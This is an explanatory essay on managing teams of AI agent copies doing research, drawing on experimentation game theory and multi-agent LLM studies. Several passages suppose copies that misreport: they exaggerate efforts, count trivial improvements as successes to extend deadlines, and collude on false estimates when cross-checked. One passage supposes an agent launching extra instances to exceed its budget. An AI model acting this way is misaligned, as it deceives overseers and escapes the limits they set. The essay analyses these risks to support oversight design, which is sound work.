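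The subjects could not have calculated an equilibrium in real time, and Hoelzemann and Klein don't suggest that they did. They experimented less as failures accumulated, and left the experimenting to others when they could. A language model trained on human writing might do something similar without any calculation. But it may not have the same reason to, because each subject earned their own payoff and copies of one model may not.

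### When copies count as separate players

Copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same interests. Suppose that two copies both want "a high score for my own run". Each cares about a different run, and one can gain at the other's expense. If both instead want the laboratory to find a better way to choose training data, they share a goal, and neither minds which of them achieves it. The game then becomes a team problem. Each copy counts the whole gain from a breakthrough, so it will keep working until its belief falls to 1/6 and gains nothing by leaving the work to the others.

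Copies can also fall between these cases. Suppose each of the four copies gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and every other copy's payoff a weight of α. Each then values a breakthrough as if 1 + 3α copies would benefit. By the earlier formula, the last copy to experiment stops at a belief of 1/(3 + 3α). With α = 0.1 that is 0.30, barely below the 1/3 at which a selfish copy stops, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.22. Slight concern for the other copies therefore doesn't help much, and the principal needs a copy that cares about the discovery itself.

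Separate payoffs aren't enough to cause free-riding. The copy must also give up something it values to run an experiment. If compute isn't counted against the copy and it gets no credit for safe work, it gains nothing by waiting for others to experiment. (It also has no reason ever to stop experimenting, which is a different problem.) And it must be able to see the others' results, because otherwise it has nothing to free-ride on.

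An operator can create all of these conditions without meaning to. Suppose an operator gives fifty copies a common log, assigns each its own token budget, and ranks them at the end of the week by useful results per token. If settling a question might take a token-intensive experiment, whichever copy runs it will fall in the ranking, while the other forty-nine can read the answer in the log using very few tokens. The operator could remove this conflict by drawing the tokens for experiments on the group's line of research from a common budget and crediting all the copies with what the group finds. A prize for the first copy to succeed would also encourage work, but it would give copies a reason to keep useful findings to themselves.

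Training is a less visible source of separate interests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. Suppose a developer trains copies in groups that share a log, and scores each copy on its own results, minus a penalty for the computing it used. A copy that reads the others' findings and skips an experiment that needs a lot of computing will often score best, so training would favour free-riding even though nobody intended it. A copy trained alone has no others to free-ride on, but a habit of saving effort might still carry over to group work.

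Scoring the whole group together removes the conflict of interest, but with fifty copies, one idle copy hardly changes the group's score, so the training does little to discourage idleness. A developer could instead credit each copy with the difference between the group's score with and without that copy's work. Calculating this takes a lot of computation, and for research it may require running the project again.

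Copies that work for different customers are separate players almost by definition. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) gives the example of language-model agents that write code or do research for their users. These agents could all benefit from pooling their results, but each would rather exploit the others' results than explore. The paper proposes a mechanism that rewards exploration with information. At each step, the participating agents first show one another which option they tried. Only those that tried the option the common plan assigned them then receive the others' results, and any agent that deviates loses access permanently.

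The order matters because if the agents exchanged results first, one of them could take the comfortable option, collect the others' findings and then leave. Barnea and colleagues prove that following the mechanism is an equilibrium and that the agents learn almost as well as a fully cooperative group, as long as the environment certifies their actions and rewards so that nobody can fake them. Exclusion also avoids the problem with conclusive breakthroughs, which is that a shirker profits when everybody hears about them. If the group can keep the news from the shirker, it has something to lose by shirking. For a single principal, exclusion would usually be a poor remedy and changing the score a better one, since a copy that doesn't know about a discovery can't use it.

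### What language-model agents have done

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, come closest to testing copies in games like these. They ran groups of ten agents, all instances of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with the same instructions, through six games of 20 rounds each. Agents could not message one another, but each always saw its own history and an anonymous summary of how the group had done. The experimenters varied how many of the other agents' past actions each agent could also see, from none to all. The study comprised 1,080 episodes, with 12 repetitions of each condition.

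In one game, about discovery, each agent chooses every round between taking a safe reward of 10 and paying 8 to try an unknown option, which always yields 24. The group's total payoff, discounted by 5% per round, rose from 1,823 when agents saw nobody else's actions to 2,031 when they saw everybody's. The best possible total was about 2,053, which required all ten agents to try the unknown option from the first round on.

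Another is a public-goods game, in which each of ten agents has 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by five and divide it equally among the agents, so each contributed token returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to its contributor. The total fell from 9,299 with no observation to 5,514 with full observation. These totals imply that the average contribution, weighted toward early rounds, dropped from about 13 tokens to about 6.

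In the other games too, more observation improved results or made little difference where an agent's own interest broadly agreed with the group's, and worsened results where it didn't. The layout of the observation links mattered only in the three games with a conflict of interest. In all three, the worst layout was two clusters joined by a single bridge, with results 13% to 33% below those of the best layout. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own bad habits while getting too little information from the rest of the group.

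The discovery game is weak evidence that copies won't free-ride on research, because it gave them little reason to. The first agent to try the unknown option made a net 16 that same round, more than the safe 10, so it gave up only certainty. The anonymous summary also included the best reward found so far in every condition, so no agent needed to watch the others to learn what they had discovered. In the game of Keller and colleagues, by contrast, most experiments on a doubtful line fail, and the copy that runs them bears the loss each time.

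The public-goods result also differs from free-riding in the theory, where a free-rider works less when she sees others working more because she can rely on them. Ilami and Heydari report that in five of the six games, including this one, agents moved toward what they saw others doing. In this game, they gave less after seeing others give less. Even when they couldn't see what others gave, they contributed about 13 tokens, although an agent that cared only about its payoff in that round would have contributed none. The decline looks more like the agents imitating one another than ten copies each calculating its own advantage.

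The study is also limited because it uses one model, far smaller than those that do research in laboratories. The experimenters adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, which is reasonable for detecting an effect but makes its size a poor guide to other settings. The instructions in the public-goods game gave each agent its own payoff, which already made the copies separate players. Running the same games with instructions that make the group's total payoff every agent's goal would be more informative.

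An agent can also explore too little when it has nobody to free-ride on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had an agent hand out arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The agent didn't know these rates but saw each helper's record. The researchers did 30 runs of 50 rounds with each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. With a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, the runs did not split into some stuck on the better helper and others stuck on the worse one.

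A gap of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds, so even a careful agent would sometimes choose the wrong helper. The agents' mistake was to stop checking so early, which also happened in larger groups. In a team of four different models answering science questions, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Telling agents to balance exploration and exploitation did not reliably fix this, and on one task agents told to do so did worse than agents that picked a partner at random. A rule that added a bonus for uncertainty did better.

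None of this is free-riding, because the agent that chose between the two helpers bore all the downside of trying the less familiar one and would have received all the benefit. Copies of such a model might abandon a promising line after three bad runs even if they all shared the principal's goal perfectly, and changing how the principal scores them would not prevent it. Neither study tests a team of copies on a long research project, so the two studies don't show how often free-riding happens there.

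### What to look for in the logs

The most useful comparison is between a group and a single copy at the same belief. In the example, one copy at a belief of 0.4 works on the line full-time, while four free-riding copies together do 0.18 of one copy's full-time work. If adding copies reduces the total work on a line that is still worth pursuing, the principal should suspect free-riding. The principal should compare the group and the single copy after equal amounts of unsuccessful copy-time rather than equal clock time, because four copies that share their failures should each stop sooner than one copy alone.

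The timing of the work may give more evidence. Free-riding copies are busy at first and then do very little, without anyone deciding to stop. A log might show copies repeatedly checking for others' results, running only the least demanding tests, or returning to routine tasks whenever another copy starts a demanding run. One copy may do most of the demanding work for a while before another takes over. Remarks such as "another agent will probably run this" in the copies' written reasoning are also worth noting.

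Apparent free-riding can be innocent. A copy that leaves an experiment to another copy may be avoiding duplication, as the principal wants. The total work on that line of research holds up if the copy takes up another part of the same question, but falls if it goes back to safe work while the line still deserves full effort. The principal should take these totals from the system that schedules the jobs, because a copy with a reason to shirk also has a reason to exaggerate its efforts.

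A copy's reaction when the others change pace also helps show whether it is free-riding. A free-rider slows down when the others speed up, whereas an imitator slows down when the others slow down. A copy that gives up too early does so even when working alone. To separate these cases, the principal can borrow Hoelzemann and Klein's design, giving the copies in some groups a common line of research and those in other groups separate lines with unrelated prospects, and keeping the same kind of log for both. If copies on a common line do less work than copies on separate lines with the same belief about their line's prospects, they are probably relying on one another.

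The principal can then test the cause by changing how the copies are scored. In half of the groups, each copy's score depends on its own results and costs, and in the other half it depends on the group's. If the copies work more under the group score, separate scoring was at least part of the problem, and group scoring is the remedy. If nothing changes, the instructions may have failed to override what the copies learned in training, or free-riding may not be the cause at all.

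## Setting limits when every copy leans toward continuing

An agent that overvalues success works for too long. In the single-copy example, an agent that acted as if a good line were worth 3 rather than 2 kept going for 1.39 units of time, when the principal wanted 0.69. A fixed limit of 0.69 would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from using anything it knows about the lines to work longer on the better ones. If it has read the code and the records of earlier attempts, it may have good reason, unknown to the principal, to think a line's chances are much better or much worse than even.

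### One agent that knows more than its principal

Guo asks how much freedom the principal should give such an agent. Both face the two-armed bandit, but they weigh success against cost differently. Guo measures this with η = (g − s)/s, the net gain from a good line per unit of safe payoff given up. With the example's numbers, η is 1 for the principal and 2 for the agent. Either of them, deciding alone, would stop at a belief of

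r / [r + (λ + r)η],

which gives the familiar 1/3 and 1/5.

Because only η matters, the bias can also come from underestimating costs. An agent that values success correctly but counts only two thirds of the cost of its computing time also has an η of 2. This may be the more common case for AI agents, since a training process can easily reward results without penalizing the computing used to produce them.

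The agent also has a private starting belief, θ, and the principal knows only how likely each value is. Once work starts, both see how much work the agent does and whether it succeeds. The principal cannot pay the agent and can only restrict what it does. Asking the agent for θ won't work, because an agent with a low θ would claim a high one to get more time.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so that the average is still 1/2. Guo proves that the best rule picks a cut-off value θ\*. An agent that starts below it may stop whenever it likes. An agent that starts above it must stop when an agent starting exactly at θ\* would have chosen to. (The proof needs a condition on the distribution of θ, which always holds when all values in a range are equally likely and the agent's η is no more than twice the principal's.)

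The principal finds θ\* by comparing how long an agent starting at θ\* wants to work with how long she would want the work to last if she knew only that θ is at least θ\*. In the example, the two times are equal at θ\* = 0.6. An agent starting there wants to continue until the odds fall from 3:2 to 1:4, which takes ln 6, or 1.79 units of time. A principal who knows only that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 puts the average at 0.75, or odds of 3:1, and wants to stop when the odds reach 1:2, which also takes ln 6.

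The deadline is therefore 1.79. An agent with a starting belief of 0.5 stops on its own after 1.39 units, twice as long as the principal would like. An agent that starts at 0.9 has to stop at 1.79, although the principal would have wanted it to continue until 2.89 had she known its starting belief. The rule allows too much time for mediocre lines of research and too little for the best ones, and the switch comes at a starting belief of 0.75. Agents with a starting belief below 0.2 never begin.

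The principal's average payoff under this rule is 1.203, compared with 1.125 under a fixed limit of 0.69 and 1.202 with no limit. If she could read the agent's belief, she would get 1.231. Nearly all the gain over the fixed limit therefore comes from letting the agent use what it knows, and the deadline adds almost nothing. The deadline matters more when the agent knows less. If θ could only be between 1/3 and 2/3, setting no limit would give 1.109, and Guo's rule would reduce to the fixed limit of 0.69, with a payoff of 1.125.

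A stronger bias also leaves less room for discretion. With θ between 0.1 and 0.9, an agent that acts as if a good line were worth 10 or more should get the fixed limit, because it would continue almost regardless of what it believed. An agent that sees no downside to continuing never stops voluntarily, so the principal learns nothing from when it stops.

### Why the deadline moves, and why the principal keeps to it

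The principal can apply the rule without knowing θ. She keeps a running belief as if the agent had started at exactly θ\*, lowers it by Bayes' rule while nothing succeeds, and ends the work when it reaches the agent's own stopping belief. In the example, the belief falls from 0.6 to 1/5. A conclusive breakthrough raises it to 1 and permanently removes the deadline.

If successes are only partial, each one raises the agent's belief that the line is good without proving it, which gives the agent more time. Guo calls this a sliding deadline. Suppose good lines produce partial successes at a rate of 1.5 per unit of copy-time and bad lines at 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds that the line is good by 3, and each unit of copy-time without one divides them by e. A success therefore moves the deadline back by ln 3, or about 1.10 units. Guo's real example of a deadline is Google Wave, a well-funded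 and much-publicised product that Google cancelled in August 2010 after it missed the goal executives had set.

The rule is also time-consistent, meaning that the principal never wants to break it later. Suppose the agent has worked for 1.79 units without a breakthrough. Any agent with a starting belief below 0.6 would have stopped by now, so this one must have started between 0.6 and 0.9. The average starting odds of 3:1 have fallen by a factor of six, to 1:2, or a belief of 1/3. The principal wants to stop at that belief, so she wants to end the work exactly at the deadline. After only 1 unit, the agents still working are those that started above 0.40, and her belief is 0.41, so she prefers to let them continue. If the agent quits before the deadline, its belief has already dropped to 1/5, and she has no reason to have it resume.

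Whether a rule is time-consistent, meaning that the principal will still want to follow it later, depends on the direction of the agent's bias. Hörner and Skrzypacz give a simple example in a survey of research on learning and experimentation. When an agent that prefers to act late says it is time to act, the principal's preferred time has already passed, so she can't use the report against the agent. An agent that prefers to act early will be honest only if the principal promises to act somewhat early too, and she still has time to break that promise after hearing the honest report. Guo likewise finds that the best rule for an agent biased toward quitting is not time-consistent.

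That matters here because some language-model agents give up too soon, as Choi and colleagues found when agents settled on one helper within a few rounds. A principal with such an agent would need to require a minimum amount of work and be unable to waive it later. She can do this fairly easily by writing the minimum into the system that schedules the jobs. Deadlines can also do harm in some settings. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) studies a decision maker who evaluates a privately informed agent that may drop out, and finds that a deadline she hasn't committed to makes her strictly worse off.

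### Four copies with the same bias

Guo's model has a single agent, and Keller and colleagues' players share the principal's valuation. The figures below come from applying Keller and colleagues' formulas to Guo's biased agent. They are arithmetic on the running example, not a published theorem.

In this example, the principal has four copies and the starting belief is known to be 1/2, so private information plays no part for now. She wants the work to end when the belief falls to 1/6, but copies that value a good line at 3 and care about the group's total will continue until it falls to 1/11. They use ln 10 = 2.30 units of copy-time instead of ln 5 = 1.61, which is 43% more than she wants.

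Copies that care only about their own payoffs free-ride and stop much sooner, at 1/5, as a single biased copy would. Together they use at most 1.39 units, 14% less than the principal wants, so free-riding nearly cancels the bias.

| Four copies | Stopping belief | Copy-time if nothing is found | Chance of missing a good line | Principal's average payoff per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, no bias | 1/6 | 1.61 | 1/5 | 1.267 |
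| Cooperating, biased | 1/11 | 2.30 | 1/10 | 1.253 |
| Self-interested, biased, full speed until they stop | 1/5 | 1.39 | 1/4 | 1.265 |
| Self-interested, biased, acting only on the belief | approaches 1/5 | approaches 1.39 | 1/4 | 1.253 |

How well the two faults offset each other depends on how fast the copies work. The principal loses almost nothing in the full-speed equilibrium that Hörner, Klein and Rady found. If the copies act only on the current belief, as in the symmetric equilibrium, they slow down sharply once the belief falls below about 0.32. The principal then loses as much from the delay as it would from the extra work of cooperating copies.

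So a developer who trains biased copies to cooperate, and changes nothing else, can make the principal worse off. In the example, if the copies were working at full speed before the training, the principal's payoff falls slightly, from 1.265 to 1.253.

A principal shouldn't rely on the cancellation either. It is exact only when

(agent's g − s) / (principal's g − s) = (μ + N) / (μ + 1),

where μ is r/λ, as before. Four copies would have to value a good line at 3.5. With ten copies the figure is 6.5, and with three it is exactly 3. A principal who happened to have the right number of copies would lose the balance by adding one more. With fifty copies and a value of 3, free-riding wins easily. The group does 1.39 units of work where the principal wants 3.93.

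The cancellation also assumes that every copy can use the discovery afterwards. If the discovery is useful only once, the principal should stop when her belief falls to 1/3, however many copies she runs. A biased copy would value that discovery at 5 rather than 3 and stop at 1/5. But if four copies each expect a quarter of the credit, each values the discovery at 1.25 and will work only while its belief is above 0.8, so they won't begin if they start from even odds.

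A limit deals with the bias more reliably. If the principal sets a limit of 1.61 units, cooperating copies will work at full speed until they reach it and then stop, which gives her the full 1.267. The limit doesn't affect self-interested copies, which stop at 1.39 anyway. This is an argument for using both cooperation and a limit, since cooperation gets the copies to do enough work at full speed and the limit prevents them from doing too much.

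Hörner and Skrzypacz point to another way to get self-interested players to work. If a player that switches to safe work can never return, it can't leave, wait for others to find something, and then rejoin. It is then an equilibrium for players to work for as long as the team should. A principal could have the scheduler bar any copy that leaves the line from returning, even after a breakthrough. The rule deters only copies that care about their own later payoffs. With biased copies, it would also remove the free-riding that was limiting the effect of their bias, and they would continue to 1/11, so this rule needs a limit too.

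Now suppose the copies do know more than the principal. Because they had the same training and read the same files, they start with roughly the same private belief. If they also cooperate, they act like a single agent working four times as fast, and Guo's theorem applies to the group. With θ between 0.1 and 0.9, the cut-off is again 0.6, and the group's deadline comes after ln 15, or 2.71, units of copy-time. A group that privately starts at 1/2 will stop itself at 2.30, later than the limit of 1.61 that the principal should set when she has the same information as the copies. She tolerates the excess because she can't distinguish this group from one with better reasons to continue.

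### Running the clock in copy-time

All these limits are amounts of work. Four copies working full-time do 1.61 units of work in 0.40 units of calendar time. In the same time, ten copies would do 4 units and two would do 0.8. An agent that can launch more instances of itself could therefore keep to a calendar deadline and still do several times as much work as the principal intended. Free-riding copies would do less than intended. The biased, self-interested group that slows down would have done only about 0.99 units by the same deadline.

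Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, derives an efficient plan that treats time the same way. Each stage of a project has a fixed total of work, and its duration is that total divided by the number of workers.

A calendar deadline can still be useful alongside a copy-time budget, because the budget doesn't run down while copies wait for one another and so puts no pressure on free-riders. Hörner and Skrzypacz mention work by Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn on deadlines as a remedy for free-riding. A principal could set a budget of 1.61 units and require the copies to use it within 0.5 units of time, which leaves four full-time copies some slack.

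The limit also needs recalculating when a new model replaces the old one. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, note that a more able agent should sometimes work longer and sometimes stop sooner. Each hour of its work is more likely to bring success if the project is feasible, but each hour of failure is also stronger evidence that it isn't. In the one-off example, where the discovery is worth 3, the budget rises from 0.69 at λ = 1 to 0.80 at λ = 2, then falls to 0.60 at λ = 4.

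A partial success should extend the deadline only once, however many copies report it. In the earlier example, one partial success extended the deadline by 1.10 units. If four copies read the same promising result in the common log and each reports it as a success, a system that counts reports will extend the deadline by 4.39 units and raise odds of 1:1 to 81:1, when they should be 3:1. Four successes in separate experiments can justify four extensions, but only to the extent that the experiments provide independent evidence.

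The principal should also define success before the work starts. In Guo's model, both parties observe successes directly. But if the copies decide what counts as a success, and each success gives them more time, biased copies have a reason to count very small improvements. A rule such as "at least a 2% gain on this test, which the copies can't edit" takes that decision away from them, though a flaw in the test could still mislead every copy.

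### Asking the copies to check one another

Tests can't measure much of what the principal wants to know. For example, after a week of failures, a copy might report that the remaining ideas are promising. A natural safeguard is to ask another copy whether it agrees.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two informed experts in turn, each with a stake in the decision. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed, and a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can then bring out the full truth. When the first expert exaggerates in a direction the second also favours, the second has no reason to correct it, whereas an expert with the opposite bias does.

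The experts in that model already know the answer, so consulting a second one can help only by making the advice more honest. Copies can differ in what they know. If one has run an experiment that the others haven't seen, asking it for the result can help even if it has the same bias. But the model's finding doesn't support consulting two copies with the same log and the same leaning, because the principal would be asking the same biased expert twice.

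The principal could try to reward honesty. *The Organization of Delegated Expertise*, by Martimort and Gromb, argues that she should reward an expert whose recommendation is later confirmed, either by the facts or by other experts. Rewarding confirmation by other experts is attractive for research that may never produce a clear outcome, but identical copies are least able to provide it because they can share the same errors.

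Suppose two copies see the same failures and both believe the line of research has a 15% chance of being good. The principal would stop the work if she knew this. She asks each copy for its estimate, gives both credit if the estimates match, and continues only if both say 30%. If both tell the truth, each gets credit and the work ends. If both say 30%, each gets credit and the extra work it wants. If only one tells the truth, neither gets credit and the work ends. Both saying 30% is an equilibrium, because a copy that expects the other to lie does best by lying too. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, because a copy that lied alone would only lose its credit, but both copies prefer the dishonest one.

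Copies may arrive at the same false number without communicating, because with the same weights, instructions and log they are likely to reason in the same way. People would have to agree on the number, and the principal could make that harder by keeping them apart. The principal could vary the wording or the order of the evidence, but that wouldn't change the copies' leaning toward continuing.

*Collusion and the organization of delegated expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) examines how to design contracts for experts when collusion is possible. A principal needs two signals about a project's value and can have one expert collect both or two experts collect one each. The right contracts depend on which parties can collude. *The Organization of Expertise in the Presence of Communication* (2009) adds that communication between experts can create synergies as well as opportunities to collude,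 and therefore does not assume that a ban is best. Banning communication between copies could remove the synergies and still not stop the copies from telling the principal the same lies.

When a laboratory stops a project, it loses most of the evidence about whether stopping was right. Halac and colleagues assume that nobody ever learns a project's quality if work ends without a success, which is realistic for much research. A laboratory could get around this by continuing a random sample of abandoned projects and comparing the outcomes with the copies' forecasts. If the correct belief is 1/6, one more unit of copy-time would bring a breakthrough about 10.5% of the time, whereas copies that claimed a belief of 1/3 would be predicting 21%. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence takes around sixty such projects, so the method suits a laboratory with many similar projects better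 than one with a single large project.

The principal could also create the opposed bias that Krishna and Morgan call for by assigning one copy to argue for stopping and scoring it on the computing time it frees for other work. This may bring out failures that the first copy played down. However, the instructions may change what the second copy argues for without changing what it prefers, and if the bias toward continuing comes from training, the copy might argue weakly for stopping. A differently trained system, or a person whose own project is waiting for the processors, is more likely to have a separate interest.

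### Which contracts work without pay

Economists have many other tools for managing researchers, but most involve payments. In Halac and colleagues' *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, the agent doesn't care about success for its own sake, has private knowledge of its ability and can hide whether it is working. The principal can charge the agent a fee at the start and offer a bonus for success that grows until a final date. Or she can pay the agent in advance and charge a penalty for each period without success. Neither contract works on a copy that has no use for money. A developer could imitate the bonuses with rewards during training, but training happens before the project begins and shapes every copy at once. The principal who delegates the research often can't change it.

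Moroni's model is closer to the case of several copies because it involves a team. A group of identical workers must complete two tasks in order, and either may be impossible. The principal can't see how hard anybody works, so she has to promise each worker more than enough to compensate for the effort. The extra pay discourages workers both from putting the work off and from leaving the first task to colleagues and joining in for the second. To reduce these payments, the principal stops the project earlier than would be efficient. She may also give identical workers unequal assignments from the start, because a worker who does less leaves the others less to free-ride on.

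Unequal assignments are easy to apply to AI copies. People may resent an arbitrary division of work, but a scheduler can put one copy on the first task and keep three away from it. Stopping early suits copies less well, because its purpose is to save on pay. If the copies share the principal's goal, or the scheduler records what they do, ending a worthwhile line of research early loses good discoveries and saves nothing. However, the scheduler doesn't record everything, and a copy can keep a processor busy with tests that are unlikely to succeed.

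In Moroni's model, the principal also prefers to reward a worker who completes the first task by giving them a longer assignment on the second rather than a bonus, because the extra work produces value. Workers want the longer assignment for the pay they can earn during it. Biased copies might want it even without pay, because they value work on the line of research more than the principal does, so extra time alone could reward them. That reward would also feed the bias, so the principal should give it only within the group's total budget.

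*Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) needs no payments, but its agent has a different bias. The agent learns in private whether an investment is good, and it wants to invest sooner than the principal does. A research equivalent is an agent that wants the laboratory to adopt a new method before the evidence is in. Suppose adopting a bad method costs each side 1, while adopting a good one is worth 3 to the agent and 1 to the principal. Both start with a belief of 1/2 that the method is good, and the discount rate r is 1. If the method is good, proof arrives at a rate of 1; if it is bad, no proof ever arrives either way. The agent wants to adopt at once, and the principal wants to wait for proof. After about 0.41 units of time without proof, the agent's belief falls to 0.4, and from then on it also prefers to wait.

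During that early period, the agent is tempted to claim a proof it doesn't have. Escobar and Zhang's principal therefore waits before acting on any claim, but waits less for later claims. In their example, a claim made today leads to investment in 5 days, and a claim made tomorrow leads to investment 4.5 days after the claim, so another day of learning delays investment by only half a day. The principal may also commit to a date on which she invests even without proof, since a longer learning period requires longer waits throughout.

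In Guo's model, a conclusive success leads to full work on the line immediately, because everybody can see it. In Escobar and Zhang's model, only the agent sees the evidence, and full work is delayed even after a true success. A principal could easily add such a delay to the process copies use to submit discoveries. But Escobar and Zhang's agent tells the truth because waiting makes it worse off. A copy that doesn't mind whether the laboratory adopts its method this week or next has no such reason to be truthful, so the delay helps only if someone uses it to check the claim.

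## Deciding which results the copies may share

In most of the models so far, every player sees every result immediately, but a principal can choose how much her copies see of one another's results. If the copies have separate interests, seeing everything tempts them to free-ride, and hiding results may get more work out of them. If they share a goal, she doesn't need to hide results to motivate them. She then has to weigh the duplicated experiments that come from hiding results against the risk that sharing them leads every copy to adopt the first decent idea.

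### Hiding results from copies with separate interests

When results are public, self-interested players experiment too little. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies the same problem with private results. Two players take turns choosing between safe work and the risky line, and each sees the other's choices but not their results. One success still proves the line good, so a player who has had one never leaves it. A player who goes back to safe work therefore reveals that all her experiments failed, while a player who continues may have found something or may still be looking.

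This ambiguity gives a copy a new reason to continue. Suppose the running example is divided into rounds, where each try on a good line succeeds with probability 0.1 and a payoff one round later counts for 90% as much. When a copy believes the line is good with probability 0.30, it gives up 0.040 in payoff by running one more experiment, and the chance of a success is worth only 0.027 to it, so on its own it would stop. But if continuing leads the other copy to suspect a hidden success and run another experiment too, the first copy can infer that experiment's result from what the other does next. The two experiments together are worth 0.049 to the first copy, and it still gives up only 0.040, so it continues.

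In this example, a copy that could not influence the other would stop experimenting when its belief fell to 0.345. If its own experiment will lead the other copy to run one too, it is willing to continue until its belief falls to 0.276. Renault and colleagues call this lower belief the encouragement cut-off.

In every equilibrium, two copies that start from even odds and have public results run seven failed experiments between them before they stop, while a team would run the efficient number, ten. With private results, the two copies run at least seven in every equilibrium, and between ten and twenty in any equilibrium where they do not randomize. Renault and colleagues prove more generally that players in these non-random equilibria do between one and two times the efficient amount of experimentation. The upper limit requires players to draw sensible conclusions from unexpected moves, for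 example that somebody who returned to safe work had no success to hide. Without that requirement, Renault and colleagues find equilibria with about 2.3 times the efficient amount, but imposing it means that no non-random equilibrium exists for some starting beliefs.

The two players cannot encourage each other forever. If both were certain to continue whatever happened, neither would learn anything from seeing the other continue. Each would have only her own growing number of failures to go on, and would eventually stop.

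A principal could use this result by showing copies which experiments the others are running and hiding the outcomes. This would be a strange way to manage them because it relies on each copy bluffing the others. It could also lead the copies to do twice the efficient amount of work, which is a poor outcome if they already tend to continue. The theorem covers two players who reason perfectly about each other's motives, and nobody has shown that language-model agents reason this way. Changing the score so that the copies share a goal is the more direct remedy.

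Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in an earlier paper with the same title, study a less restrictive version in which payoffs are private but players can send free messages at any time. A player who knows that the line is good has no reason to lie about it, so honest reports are possible, and the design question is how long to delay them. If the players are optimistic enough at the start, delaying reports can support the efficient amount of experimentation. For copies, this could mean a shared log that opens once a day, so that until it opened, no copy could rely on another's latest result or be discouraged by another's latest failure.

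Hiding effort has different effects from hiding outcomes. In Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011), everybody hears of a success at once, but nobody sees how hard the others work. Each member of the team puts work off, hoping that somebody else's success will make it unnecessary, and the team's effort dwindles but never quite stops. A deadline helps because it leaves less time for somebody else to do the work. Letting the members watch one another doesn't necessarily help. Colleagues who see that a lot of work has failed become more pessimistic and do less, so each member has a reason to hold back to avoid discouraging the others. The principal should know how much work each copy does, but the copies may not need to know how much the others do.

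Sometimes the principal can do better only by changing what she hides and how she rewards success at the same time. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu ask how a fixed prize can draw the most innovation out of competitors. Announcing a success immediately and giving the whole prize to the first competitor to succeed are each the best choice given the other. Yet the contest can sometimes draw out more innovation by changing both, so that it hides successes until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then.

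The one-off example shows why. Four copies compete for a prize of 3, and work costs 1 per unit of copy-time.

| Contest | Copy-time if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|
| Successes announced, first to succeed takes all | 0.69 |
| Successes hidden, first to succeed takes all | 0.46 |
| Successes hidden, prize divided equally | 0.86 |

When successes are announced, each copy infers from silence that the other three have failed too, and all four soon give up. Hiding successes removes this discouragement, but under winner-takes-all each copy is then discouraged by the possibility that another has already won. Dividing the prize removes most of this second discouragement, since a late success still earns a share. Hiding successes also wastes work, because copies keep looking for something that another copy has already found. A principal who could pay the discovery's full value would choose the first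 contest and stop at 0.69.

### What copies waste when they work apart

Copies that share a goal have no reason to free-ride or bluff. In Ilami and Heydari's games, letting agents see more of one another's actions mostly helped where their interests aligned. Sharing results helps such copies avoid duplicate work, since they may otherwise unknowingly run the same experiment, especially if they had the same training.

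*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) measured this loss. The system usually runs nine agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six run experiments, and three analysts study the results and propose new ones. The agents share a log of every experiment, the best program so far, a list of dead ends, and a forum where they criticise proposals before using computing time on them. They also form teams around research directions and can reorganise them when progress stops.

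One of their tasks was to improve the training of a small language model, with five minutes of training per experiment. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better, and the starting program scored 0.998. In one version of the system, six agents worked without seeing each other's results. Five of the six found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text processed per training step, within their first two experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that duplicate experiments used about a third of the budget.

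| What the agents could see | Best score within 50 experiments |
|---|---|
| Six agents, each seeing only its own work | 0.9833 |
| Shared records, no discussion | 0.9814 |
| Shared records and discussion, teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 |
| Shared records and discussion, teams free to change | 0.9777 |
| One agent working alone | 0.9790 |

The isolated agents and the full system differed by 0.0056, about eight times the variation that Gao and colleagues measured between random seeds. Three runs of the full system ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the isolated version also lacked the three analysts, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

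A single agent given as many experiments as the six isolated agents had in total did better than the best of them. It could build each experiment on everything before it, while each isolated agent had only about eight experiments to build on. Because the isolated agents couldn't see each other's results, they repeated experiments and couldn't combine the useful changes that several of them had found along different paths.

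Sharing the records closed only about a third of the gap. Without discussion, the teams still tried overlapping ranges of the same settings, and they needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable full run to get near its score. Agents that shared everything but had to stay in assigned teams did no better than isolated agents.

The isolated agents again did worse than the full system on three biomedical tasks. The gap was largest in predicting which cells communicate with one another, where the isolated agents scored 0.435 and the full system scored 0.924 (higher is better). In predicting whether a drug interferes with a heart protein, the isolated agents scored 0.853 and the full system scored 0.867, but the full system's average over three runs was also 0.853. Most of these comparisons use only one run per version.

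Even when copies share all their results, adding more doesn't always help. On the language-model task, teams of two, four and nine agents ended within 0.0001 of one another, while a team of fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. Gao and colleagues advise treating duplicate proposals and rediscovered dead ends as signs that a team is too large.

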